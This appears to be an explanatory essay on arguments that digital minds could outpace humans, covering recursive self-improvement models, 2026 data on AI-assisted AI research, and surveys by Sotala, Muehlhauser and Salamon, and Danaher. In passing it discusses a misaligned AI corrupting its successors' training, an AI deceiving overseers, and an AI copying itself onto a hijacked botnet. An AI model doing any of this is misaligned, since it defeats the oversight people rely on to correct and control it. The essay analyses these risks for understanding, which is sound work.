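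The entry on hardware compares the growth of computing power with human evolution. Over about five million years, the human line increased its prefrontal capacity sixfold relative to other primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it increases sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so a sixfold increase in computing power wouldn't necessarily raise a program's intelligence as much as the prefrontal increase raised that of human ancestors.

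Some entries are more informative than others. An engineer can check whether a program runs on more machines, but "everything evolution just didn't think of" means only that there are probably more advantages to find. Yudkowsky also listed the advantages humans had, including far more raw computing power than any machine of 2002 and a design with a long record of working. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), he said he had since changed many of the opinions in the paper.

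### Access to code and understanding of it

Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex who has to paint one pixel at a time. People recognize a chair at once but have to work out what a page of code does. He proposed giving a seed AI a sensory modality for code, or "codic modality", which would do for programs what vision does for objects. With it, the AI might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

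*Sensory modality for code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a sense for code to a vision program that watches robot football through a camera above the field. The program finds unusual pixels, groups them into coloured shapes, combines the shapes into robots and a ball, locates these on the field, and tracks them from one picture to the next. The rest of the AI receives only positions and movements. A sense for code might similarly replace a group of instructions with a box labelled "sorts a list", then replace a group of boxes with a larger box. Choosing the label is difficult because it requires working out what the instructions are for, regardless of how they were written.

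A commenter on *Sensory modality for code* objected that code can't be compressed, since nobody can describe an optimally efficient program in fewer bits than it already occupies. But a sense for code could leave out detail, just as the football camera leaves out the robots' texture, which the AI doesn't need.

Without this kind of understanding, a machine gains little from access to its source code. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers also make those instructions more efficient. Suppose an engineer runs a compiler on its own source code and gets a version that works 20% faster. The new version still performs the same translations, so running it on the same source code again produces another copy of itself, with no further speedup.

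An upload would be in a similar position. Chloe, the contract lawyer, could open the file that records every connection in her brain, but she wouldn't know which ones to change. Yudkowsky later compared biological brains to "undocumented spaghetti code". Chloe could alter connections at random in copies of herself and see what happened, but most of the copies would probably be worse off, and they might object to being experimented on.

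### When gains die out and when they grow

Suppose a machine scores 100 on some measure of its ability to design AI, and its first redesign adds 10 points. Each gain then lets it find another *r* times as large. After *n* rounds the total gain is 10 × (1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *r*), or 10*n* if *r* is exactly 1. When *r* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − *r*).

| *r* | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
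|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

The compiler has an *r* of 0 because its first gain leads to no others. When *r* is near 1, a small difference in its value has a very large effect in the long run, though an observer might not notice the difference for several rounds.

Programmers usually keep working while the machine improves itself. If their work adds 10 points a round, the gain in each round is 10 plus *r* times the previous gain. For *r* below 1, the gain settles at 10/(1 − *r*) points a round, which is 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. An AI could therefore make progress ten times as fast as the programmers would alone, but its gains would shrink toward zero if they stopped working.

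Yudkowsky asked in 2002 whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would reveal enough opportunities to make the next one. He called a process weakly self-improving if whatever makes the improvements stays the same. Human culture is an example, since knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge, but the brains that find it have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also change whatever makes them. He concluded that we can't use the history of culture to predict how fast a seed AI would improve. Its progress might be slower than exponential while the AI was weak, and faster than exponential later.

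Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 chapter on global risk that slow progress in AI research doesn't mean an AI would progress slowly once it could improve itself, because different things limit the two speeds.

The ratio needn't stay constant, so a machine could improve quickly for a while and then get stuck. Yudkowsky thought it would be too much of a coincidence for it to get stuck exactly at the human level. His argument holds as long as nothing ties the machine to that level. But if the machine learned mainly from human writing, a slowdown near human ability would not be a coincidence.

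### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in 2008 in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias. Both expected machines to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought one project might get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own AI, and Hanson disagreed.

In an essay called *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson argued that useful innovations would come from many places and spread. Suppose, in the model, that every 10 points of improvement anywhere lead to 10.5 points of further improvement, but only 0.1 of these come from the project that made the original improvement. The ratio for the world is 1.05, so progress accelerates. The ratio for the project alone is 0.01, so it would soon stop improving if it cut itself off. If most of the 10.5 points arose inside one project and its rivals couldn't copy them, that project would get further and further ahead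 of the rest of the world.

They had very little evidence from actual self-improving programs. One case was EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries, and it could revise those heuristics. Yudkowsky granted that it had stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough new ones, which in the terms used here means *r* was below 1. He thought a machine with real insight into its own design would do better, but nobody had one to test.

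In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can invest its thinking in more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The return is how much extra thinking it gets for the thinking it invests. He used the symbol *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, for this ratio and described what people might believe about its value.

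If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this is that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. Suppose the return on work is the base-10 logarithm of the units of work done, so that a million units return 6. If the machine adds those 6 units to the original million, the next return is about 6.000003, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing.

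If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested what they earned and discovered, and machines might join them in doing so. The economy's doubling time would shorten gradually, perhaps to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

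A *k* well above 1 gives an "intelligence explosion". The argument is that no human discovery has ever let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so past growth rates are a poor guide to a mind that can do both.

Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue against the fizzle. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison suggests that greater intelligence was not exponentially harder for evolution to reach, at least up to our level. It is weaker evidence about engineers, who may run into different obstacles.

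Computer chess provides evidence both for and against the fizzle argument. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear increases in its rating, as the argument predicts. But a given difference in rating corresponds to a given chance of winning, so a linear increase can still turn a program that usually loses into one that usually wins. Chess algorithms had also recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and a fizzle argument based only on computing power omits that improvement.

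### How long each round takes

Yudkowsky took *k* from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. According to Yudkowsky, if the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast.

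An AI's software is usually quicker to change than its hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, treats the time each cycle of improvement takes as a neglected part of the problem.

The essay starts from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies for a given amount of computing power, *C*. The total labour is then *CA*. The model says that efficiency grows at the rate:

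d*A*/d*t* = δ(*CA*)<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much extra researchers help, given that they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup> if computing power stays constant.

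Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 13%. Progress then slows but doesn't stop, a milder result than in the simple model. The equation describes AI labour becoming more plentiful, and the essay notes that it leaves out any gain from making the AI researchers cleverer.

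When λ is larger than β, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. As with the speed explosion, this can't happen if each round takes at least some fixed amount of time, though growth could still be faster than exponential until it reached some other limit.

### Objections to self-redesign

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that intelligence may depend on interactions so complex that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole system from the rules for its parts. He had in mind systems like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit into a few lines, but people found its "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, by running the game, not by reading the rules. If minds work like this, an AI could know every line of its code and still be unable to predict which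 change would make it cleverer.

The AI could test a change to its design on a copy of itself to see whether it works. This doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and evolution produced intelligence without one. But each round of testing takes time and hardware, and a test may miss faults that take months to appear. So Loosemore's objection is a reason to expect slower rounds and more failed changes, but it doesn't rule out improvement.

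*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that relies on such tests. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The newer system keeps an archive of programming agents, picks some of them, lets them modify their own code, and tests the results. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. It did significantly better than a version without self-improvement, so improved agents seem to have made better modifications too. However, the agents changed only their tools and working methods, not the underlying language model.

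Another objection is that intelligence is a collection of many separate tricks. If so, getting better at one might not help with the others, and *r* would be small. Yudkowsky also thought of a mind as having many specialised parts, but ones that depend on each other. Yudkowsky blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single secret of intelligence.

He would have to reply that some tricks help with many others. A machine that gets better at programming can write better tools for vision, planning and mathematics. How much this helps is a question of fact, and could differ from one skill to the next. A machine that became brilliant at programming might still choose poor experiments, and its rate of improvement would then depend on whoever chose the experiments.

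Trained neural networks pose a different problem. The abilities of today's language models lie in billions of numbers adjusted during training, so someone who opens the file sees no instructions to rewrite. Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI, which emphasizes source code, hardly fits such a system. A network like this has about as much information about its own workings as Chloe has about hers.

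But people write the program that trains the network, and both people and an AI can read it. The AI can look for a better training method, prepare better data or design better chips without knowing what any of the numbers in its own network does.

### Editing itself and building a successor

An AI that improves a training program helps make a new AI but doesn't change itself. Yudkowsky's use of "self-improvement" in 2013 already covered this, since he included writing a successor, building a better chip factory and earning money for more server time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" just as broadly, even for cases where people still do almost all the work. The broad definition makes sense for measuring progress, because a lab gets a better AI whether the old one changes itself or helps make a new one.

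An agent that edits its own tools can use the new versions immediately, but a new model can't contribute anything until a lab has trained and tested it, which can take months.

How an AI changes its design also matters for its goals. An AI that edits a small part of itself may be able to leave its goals unchanged, but one that helps train a new network can't be sure what goals the network will have. If it cares about that, it has a reason to hold back or interfere. The Forethought essay warns that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. People usually decide when to train a successor and whether to release it, so they have a chance to catch such corruption if they can detect it.

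### AI research by AI in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns AI systems that help to build their successors. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% six months later, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

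These figures are compatible. By Amdahl's law, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26% instantly. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher.

Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI might get good at programming before it matched people overall looks right so far. But language models learned to program from enormous quantities of existing code and text, so nobody had to design a sensory modality for code.

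A speed-up of less than two shows that *r* is below 0.5 only if the feedback has settled and people's work has been steady. After a single round, even an *r* of 0.9 gives only 1.9 times the progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of delay in its model, counting the whole time from an improvement in AI to the more productive research that results. It also allows for gains lost on the way, for example when new code waits for a reviewer.

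Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the strength of the feedback from existing data. They used elasticities, which are the percentage changes in one thing when another changes by 1%. In an invented example, 10% better AI makes research 4% more productive, which makes the next AI 2% better. The elasticities are 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.2. A 10% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of only 2%, and the loop can't sustain itself.

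Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the real loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They also allowed that AI might get better at benchmarks for AI research without getting better at much else. The simple model would then show a rising score while the economy benefited little.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on whole research questions. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

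Two papers are a very small sample, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. But the result resembles a stage that Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which the AI has taken over a significant part of the work but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. In the next stage, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but the programmers are better at it.

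Anthropic has described several ways AI development could go, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress could stall, people could keep control of the direction while AI made them far more productive, or AI could take over the whole development loop. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely because it saw no sign of the trend flattening, but that is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time.

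## How did the surveys of 2012 organise the advantages?

By 2010, the reasons for expecting digital minds to outdo people were scattered across papers on brains, economics and global risk. Sotala (2010) sorted some of them into four groups in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, written for a philosophy conference. He then wrote a longer version, which had begun as a collaboration with Zack M. Davis, and posted a rough draft on LessWrong for comments. Readers told him that it lacked substance, that its ideas for improving uploads were unimaginative, and that it should mention Yudkowsky's proposed sense for code, which Sotala had cut from an earlier version. He restored it in the version published in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2012.

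### Sotala's four categories

Because Sotala measured advantages by optimization power and not by intelligence alone, ten thousand ordinary copies can be an advantage even if none of them is cleverer than a person. And because he was comparing digital minds with humans, a weakness in human thinking could count too. His list has four categories:

- Hardware advantages: superior processing power, which he divided into superior serial power (thinking faster) and increased parallel power and memory (considering more at once).
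- Self-improvement advantages: improving algorithms, designing new mental modules, and modifiable motivation systems.
- Co-operative advantages: copyability, perfect co-operation, superior communication, and transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps: biases from computational limitations or false assumptions, human-centric biases, and biases from socially motivated cognition.

He also defined disadvantages as factors that may leave digital minds with less optimization power than humans. He didn't give them a separate category, but mentioned the few he noticed among the advantages.

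Sotala's figures on algorithms come from a 2010 report by the US President's council of science advisers, which compared how fast computers could solve a production planning problem in 1988 and in 2003. They were about 43 million times as fast in 2003, so a calculation that took one minute then would have taken 82 years in 1988. Better hardware alone, a factor of about 1,000, would have cut the 82 years to a month, while better algorithms alone, a factor of about 43,000, would have cut them to 17 hours.

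This was a single planning problem with a precisely defined answer, and people made all the improvements. It shows that a working algorithm can be tens of thousands of times slower than necessary, but not that the algorithms in a mind are that inefficient.

A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, such as faces or language. Specialisation helps because a module can exploit regularities in the information it handles. Finding a name in a jumbled list of a million may take a million checks, but a method that uses alphabetical order can find it in a sorted list in at most 20. Sotala thought that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equal hardware. Such a mind would benefit most from a better module for designing modules.

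In a passage he cut from the paper, he illustrated what a missing module might be like. Children of about two understand "one" but no other number. They learn "two" some months later, then "three", and soon afterwards grasp counting in general. A person who never took that last step could be intelligent in other ways but couldn't do mathematics. We may lack other such abilities without knowing it.

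But a designer has to find the regularities before building a module that exploits them. Recent AI developers have mostly skipped this step. They use much the same training method for text, pictures and program code, and the network learns the regularities during training. Specialised parts may form inside the network without anyone designing them.

### Changing what a mind wants to do

People procrastinate, get bored and burn out. Sotala pointed out that an AGI might not need boredom, and that someone might edit an upload's brain state to remove the effects of boredom and fatigue. Shulman's alternative was to replace tired copies with rested ones.

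Never tiring could be worth more than a moderate gain in speed. Sotala calculated that a mind 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month every year. A person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A mind of the same speed and ability that never tired could work all 168, or 4.2 times as many.

But boredom is useful, because it makes people give up on work that is getting nowhere. A mathematician who couldn't get bored might spend ten years on a hopeless proof. Anyone who removed boredom from a mind would have to give it another way to decide when to stop.

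Sotala was more worried about wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. His example was an upload who is distressed that her friends might die, and removes the distress by making herself falsely believe that they are always alive. Afterwards she may not want to undo the change, because she no longer believes that anything is wrong. One reader of his draft suggested using something similar to solve the problem of motivation. A separate copy of a mind could decide when the working copy had earned a reward, which would work as long as the separate copy stayed honest.

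A mind could also damage its goals without deluding itself. If Chloe, the contract lawyer, edited out her dislike of tedious documents, she might also stop caring whether the contracts were fair. Sotala mentioned that a mind could try to prove that a change wouldn't affect its goals, or make modified copies of itself and test them intensively. Chloe couldn't state her goals exactly enough for a proof. She could judge the copies without such a statement, but the tests could miss a change that takes years to show.

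### Passing on a skill without the rest of the mind

If Ana knows tax law and Chloe knows contracts, copying them produces more tax lawyers and more contract lawyers, but nobody who knows both. Sotala suggested that digital minds might share individual skills as self-contained modules. He called this a special case of copying, but unlike copying whole minds, it would let one mind combine skills that others had learned. If 100 minds each spent a year learning a different skill and then exchanged modules, each would have 100 skills, which would take a century to learn one after another.

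In the extreme version, which Sotala took from an earlier paper by Bostrom, a whole population relies on very few shared modules for its skills, and each mind learns only a few things for itself. Such a population would learn very efficiently, but it would be fragile, because a fault in the contracts module would affect everyone who used it.

This depends on how far skills can be separated. Chloe's skill at contracts includes knowing what clients tend to forget, which judges are strict and when the other side is bluffing. Much of that knowledge may rely on memories and habits she also uses elsewhere, and a module without them might include legal knowledge but give poor advice.

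AI developers can already transfer skills in a limited way. They can train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a network handles one kind of task, and distribute it separately from the network. But an adapter works only with the network it was trained for, or a very close relative, so it spreads a skill among copies that could have shared it anyway if the developer had copied the whole network again. Transferring skills between minds with different designs, like Ana and Chloe, is much harder.

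### Human biases as an advantage for the other side

Sotala's fourth category differs from the others because its items are facts about people. A machine with none of the first three kinds of advantage could still do better than a person who kept making the same mistake.

Some mistakes come from mental shortcuts. When people are asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, they tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. This often works, but it ignores any reason why the growth might stop. People can look for such reasons, but they have to remember to do it. A digital mind might edit the shortcut so that it always checked the easy answer before accepting it. Sotala noted that people who score higher on intelligence tests are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computing capacity causes at least some human errors.

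The human-centric biases matter most in a conflict. People tend to imagine other minds, including God and AI, as if they were human, even when experimenters tell them not to. Sotala's explanation was that other people were among the most important things our ancestors had to predict, and that nobody had practice with other kinds of minds. We are not even good at predicting ourselves, since calm people overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry or aroused.

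He accepted that an AGI might share this handicap, because it could begin with no good model of people. But people change slowly. If digital minds can redesign themselves easily, whatever people learn about them may soon be out of date.

His third group of biases comes from the social uses of belief. Someone who sincerely expects to succeed finds it easier to recruit allies, so evolution may have favoured confidence over accuracy. People may also form an opinion from an emotional reaction and then look for respectable reasons to hold it. Sotala thought a mind without these biases could be "immensely more effective" at reaching true theories.

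Sotala thought that an AGI might never have human biases. That is plausible for a mind designed from first principles, but today's language models learn from human writing and can pick up people's errors along with their knowledge. He had been more cautious in his 2010 paper, where he wrote that the first AIs might have even more severe limitations than people and need much time and effort to improve.

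People also have institutions that catch errors, such as peer review. Bach, whom Sotala cited, had argued in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them stronger without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replied that an organisation can do more at once by hiring more people, but can't make any of them think faster, and that working in a group introduces its own errors, such as groupthink. Organisations also can't design new mental modules.

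This answers the claim that organisations already have everything a digital mind would have. Bach's other point, that AGI would make organisations more powerful, is harder to dismiss. A company that runs thousands of digital minds has their advantages as long as it controls them, and a person competing with the company may not care whether the company or its software is the more powerful agent.

### Where the 12,000 copies came from

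For copyability, Sotala estimated how many copies of itself a single mind might run on stolen hardware. He began with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. Its 290,000 active machines could together reach about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each volunteer's machine supplied 10<sup>15</sup> / 290,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second.
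2. Sotala assumed future computers 100 times as powerful, which gives 3.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> each.
3. The largest botnet in his sources, a network of computers that criminals had taken over, had 350,000 machines. Together such machines would supply about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.
4. If a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the botnet can run about 12,000.

He called the estimate relatively conservative, because it assumed that a digital mind could hack no better than the best human criminals. The other assumptions are not all so cautious, as small changes to them show:

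| Inputs | Copies |
|---|---|
| As Sotala chose them | 12,000 |
| A mind needs 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second | 1.2 million |
| A mind needs 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,200 |
| A mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.12 |
| The botnet has 3,500 machines | 120 |

The estimate depends most on how much computing power each mind requires. Sotala cited estimates for an AGI that included 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>, and his 10<sup>13</sup> lies between them. For an upload, he gave a likely range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. Even at the bottom of that range, an upload would have to capture eight such botnets to run one copy of herself. The size of the botnet matters next most, because another study he cited found that botnets rarely had more than a few thousand effective machines.

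The power of each machine is uncertain too. In 2010 Sotala had put the best personal computers at 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, about 29 times the Folding@home average. If every machine in the botnet were 100 times as good as that, each could run a whole mind and there would be 350,000 copies. If the machines were only average, each copy would have to be spread over 29 of them in different homes.

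The estimate leaves out the delay this creates. A message between two home computers often takes tens of milliseconds, while neighbouring neurons can pass on a signal in a few milliseconds. If each step of a thought had to wait for results from a computer in another house, the copy would think more slowly than a person. Sotala had remarked in 2010 that coordination between copies would depend on bandwidth, which he found difficult to estimate, and the same is true of coordination between the parts of a single copy.

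### Hardware overhang

The estimate is based on the assumption that a mind has to find more hardware. In a hardware overhang, that hardware is already available because computers have improved faster than the software for digital minds. When somebody writes the software, there is far more computing power than it needs.

Suppose a machine that can run one mind costs $1 million today, and the price of computing halves every 18 months. If the software takes another 15 years, the price will have halved ten times, and $1 million will buy enough computing to run about a thousand minds. The delay gives people 15 more years to prepare, but they then face a much larger population of digital minds on the first day the software works. Vinge had used the same reasoning to argue that the first machine of human ability would have computing power to spare.

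In Sotala's most dramatic example, from his 2010 paper, researchers build hardware powerful enough to emulate a brain in full biological detail, study the emulation, and find a far more efficient program that does the same job. Running that program on the same hardware, a mind might think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds, a speed-up of 100 million. He assumed the brain actually does 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, so the hardware would need to do about 10<sup>19</sup>, near the low end of his range for an emulation. The calculation also treats all that power as serial speed. Much of it would be parallel, and by Amdahl's law parallel hardware doesn't speed up steps that have to happen in order.

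Large language models did not arrive with an overhang of this kind. Training them required some of the biggest computers in the world, so there was no vast stock of idle hardware. But the chips that train a model can run many copies of it afterwards, which is a different kind of surplus. A discovery about algorithms could still create an overhang suddenly. If someone found a way to run the same model with a hundredth of the computation, existing data centres could run up to a hundred times as many copies.

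For the same reason, Sotala did not find slow development reassuring. Digital minds might stay weak for years, or roughly equal to people, until a breakthrough in hardware or software upset the balance. They might also form coalitions that kept each other in check until something happened to one side. Computing is still very far from its physical limits. Sotala cited a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in theory perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second, a million billion times the highest estimate for an upload. So if hardware stopped improving for a decade, nobody could assume that it had stopped for good.

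He still thought planners should consider a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, because it would leave them the least time to react. A slower takeoff poses a different danger, because people who have lived safely beside digital minds for twenty years may have stopped preparing for anything else.

### Eleven items, two conditions

Near the end of the survey, Sotala identified two main conditions that the advantages depend on. The first is that hardware keeps improving. Superior processing power depends entirely on this improvement, which also strengthens copyability, superior communication, new mental modules and the overcoming of biases. The second is that minds are easy to understand and modify. Parallel power, perfect co-operation, superior communication, transfer of skills, new modules and the overcoming of biases rely on this to some degree.

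Parallel power belongs in the second group because a million extra processors would not make Chloe's emulation any cleverer until somebody worked out how to connect them to the rest of her brain. Sotala left improved algorithms and modifiable motivation out of this group, though both require a mind that someone can modify. In his conclusions he wrote more broadly that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on the mind being modifiable.

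Sotala's advantages depend, to different degrees, on minds being easy to modify, so together they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent advantages would be. Suppose six advantages each have a 50% chance of being real. If the chances are independent, the probability that all six fail is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If all six are real if minds are easy to modify and not otherwise, and that condition has a 50% chance of holding, the probability that all six fail is 50%. Sotala's list falls between these two cases.

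If minds do turn out to be easy to modify, several advantages that depend on this would become available at about the same time, and people who had prepared for one would have to deal with the rest.

The human handicaps category overlaps with the self-improvement and hardware categories. A digital mind gets rid of a bias either by rewriting its algorithms, which is already a self-improvement advantage, or by having enough computing power not to need the mental shortcut behind it, which is a hardware advantage. The exceptions are the biases that make people misjudge digital minds, since those would help a machine even if it never changed.

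### Muehlhauser and Salamon's seven

Muehlhauser and Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* in the same year. They put the advantages of AI into a single list, without categories. The headings are theirs:

- Increased computational resources: a skull limits the size of a brain, but a machine could fill a warehouse.
- Communication speed: nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, and computer hardware is much faster.
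- Increased serial depth: a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in a row.
- Duplicability: once one AI exists, making another means copying software.
- Editability: people can make precise, repeatable changes to a digital mind, but not to a living brain.
- Goal coordination: a group of copies with shared goals avoids some of the problems that limit human groups.
- Improved rationality: designers could make a machine that forms the best plan it can and follows it, however tedious the plan is.

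Muehlhauser and Salamon's second heading, communication speed, concerns signals travelling inside a mind, so it belongs with Sotala's serial power. It is easy to confuse with his superior communication, which means that minds understand each other better and exchange more information.

To suggest what more computing resources might achieve, they noted that human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.35 among humans. That correlation means brain size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ. Human brains also differ from chimpanzee brains in organisation, so we can't attribute the whole difference in ability to size.

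Their point about duplicability is stronger. When a person learns to do a job 10% better, only that worker improves, but if one AI becomes 10% better at earning money from the same hardware, its owner can replace all the other AIs with copies of it and improve the whole workforce by 10%.

They also posted a draft on LessWrong, where a commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion* proposed another advantage, an exact memory of one's own past thinking. An AI that stored occasional snapshots of itself and a record of its inputs could replay any earlier moment and find exactly where it had gone wrong. People mostly remember their conclusions and forget how they reached them. The AI could also collect test puzzles and try changes on copies of itself. But the same records would help its overseers, who could replay the moment when it decided to deceive them.

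The five treatments line up only roughly, because the writers divided the subject in different places:

| Advantage | Good | Vinge | Yudkowsky (2002) | Sotala | Muehlhauser and Salamon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Components a million times as fast as neurons | Weak superhumanity | Massive serialism | Superior serial power | Communication speed; increased serial depth |
| Parallel capacity and memory | A strength of brains that machines must match | Computing power to spare | Adding and absorbing new hardware | Increased parallel power and memory | Increased computational resources |
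| Accuracy and exact records | Reliable components | – | Precise calculation, lossless storage | – | – |
| Copying | Barely discussed | Copying pieces of a self | No entry | Copyability | Duplicability |
| Shared goals | Rival machines might merge | – | No entry | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination |
| Communication between minds | Linked machines act as one | Exchange at many rates | Agglomerativity | Superior communication | – |
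| Sharing skills | – | Merging pieces of selves | Agglomerativity | Transfer of skills | Part of duplicability |
| Redesign | Machines design better machines | Follows Good | Recursive self-enhancement | Improving algorithms | Editability |
| New senses or modules | – | – | New sensory modalities | New mental modules | Part of editability |
| Better motivation | – | – | Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Modifiable motivation systems | Improved rationality |
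| Freedom from human bias | – | – | Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Human handicaps | Improved rationality |

Speed and redesign appear in every column. Both surveys of 2012 treat copying as a major advantage, but it is among the least covered in the earlier columns, because Hanson, who did most to develop it, was writing about uploads and wages. Motivation and bias are also late additions. Good and Vinge asked how machines might exceed human intelligence at its best, whereas the later writers also asked how often people fail to use the intelligence they have.

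The table has no row for what people do better, and neither survey of 2012 lists such advantages. Good had earlier credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination, in a remark collected at organism.earth. Yudkowsky had listed several human advantages in 2002.

### Danaher's question

In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's survey in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He gave the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that future AIs would have decisive advantages over people, and asked which other arguments depended on it.

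One was Good's. Danaher reasoned that a machine can start an intelligence explosion only if it beats people at every kind of thinking needed to create intelligent machines. His version of the explosion is also more demanding than Good's, because each machine has to exceed its predecessor by a larger margin than the last one did. The other was what he called the doomsday argument:

1. If something is vastly more powerful than us and has goals that conflict with ours, doom is likely to follow.
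2. Any greater-than-human AI we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
3. It is also likely to have goals that conflict with ours.
4. So if we create such an AI, doom is likely.

The Decisive Advantage Thesis supports the second premise. An AI with hostile goals but no more power than a hostile person would be nothing new to worry about. The argument also needs its premises to be more than just likely. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

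Danaher thought Sotala's items made a reasonably powerful case, but he doubted some of them. He wasn't sure perfect cooperation was as straightforward as it sounded, because self-interest might be a useful trick that any superintelligent machine would adopt, and even ants don't cooperate perfectly. He also noted that some operations involved in intelligence might not divide among parallel processors. He found modifiable motivation easier to believe in, and admitted that distraction and weakness of will often stopped him from learning new skills.

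His main reservation was that an advantage has to be of the right kind for the argument it is meant to support. A million tireless copies of an ordinary accountant might be very powerful as a group, which would support the doomsday argument if their goals were hostile. But they might know nothing about designing AI, so they would lend little support to the Explosion Thesis. A single machine that was brilliant at designing its successors would support the Explosion Thesis even if it had no money, allies or power over anyone.

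Danaher thought both arguments needed more work, though he considered the doomsday argument stronger. Sotala had listed properties that might help a mind with almost anything. To connect those properties to either conclusion, someone still had to say what the mind would do with them and how much better than its opponents it would have to be.

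## How did Bostrom's 2014 book rearrange the advantages?

Danaher wanted someone to say what a digital mind would do with its advantages. The following year, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added six superpowers but kept the list of properties. Chapter 3 lists ten advantages of digital minds, and chapter 6 lists the superpowers. Bostrom's earlier papers had mixed the two.

### Bostrom's lists before the book

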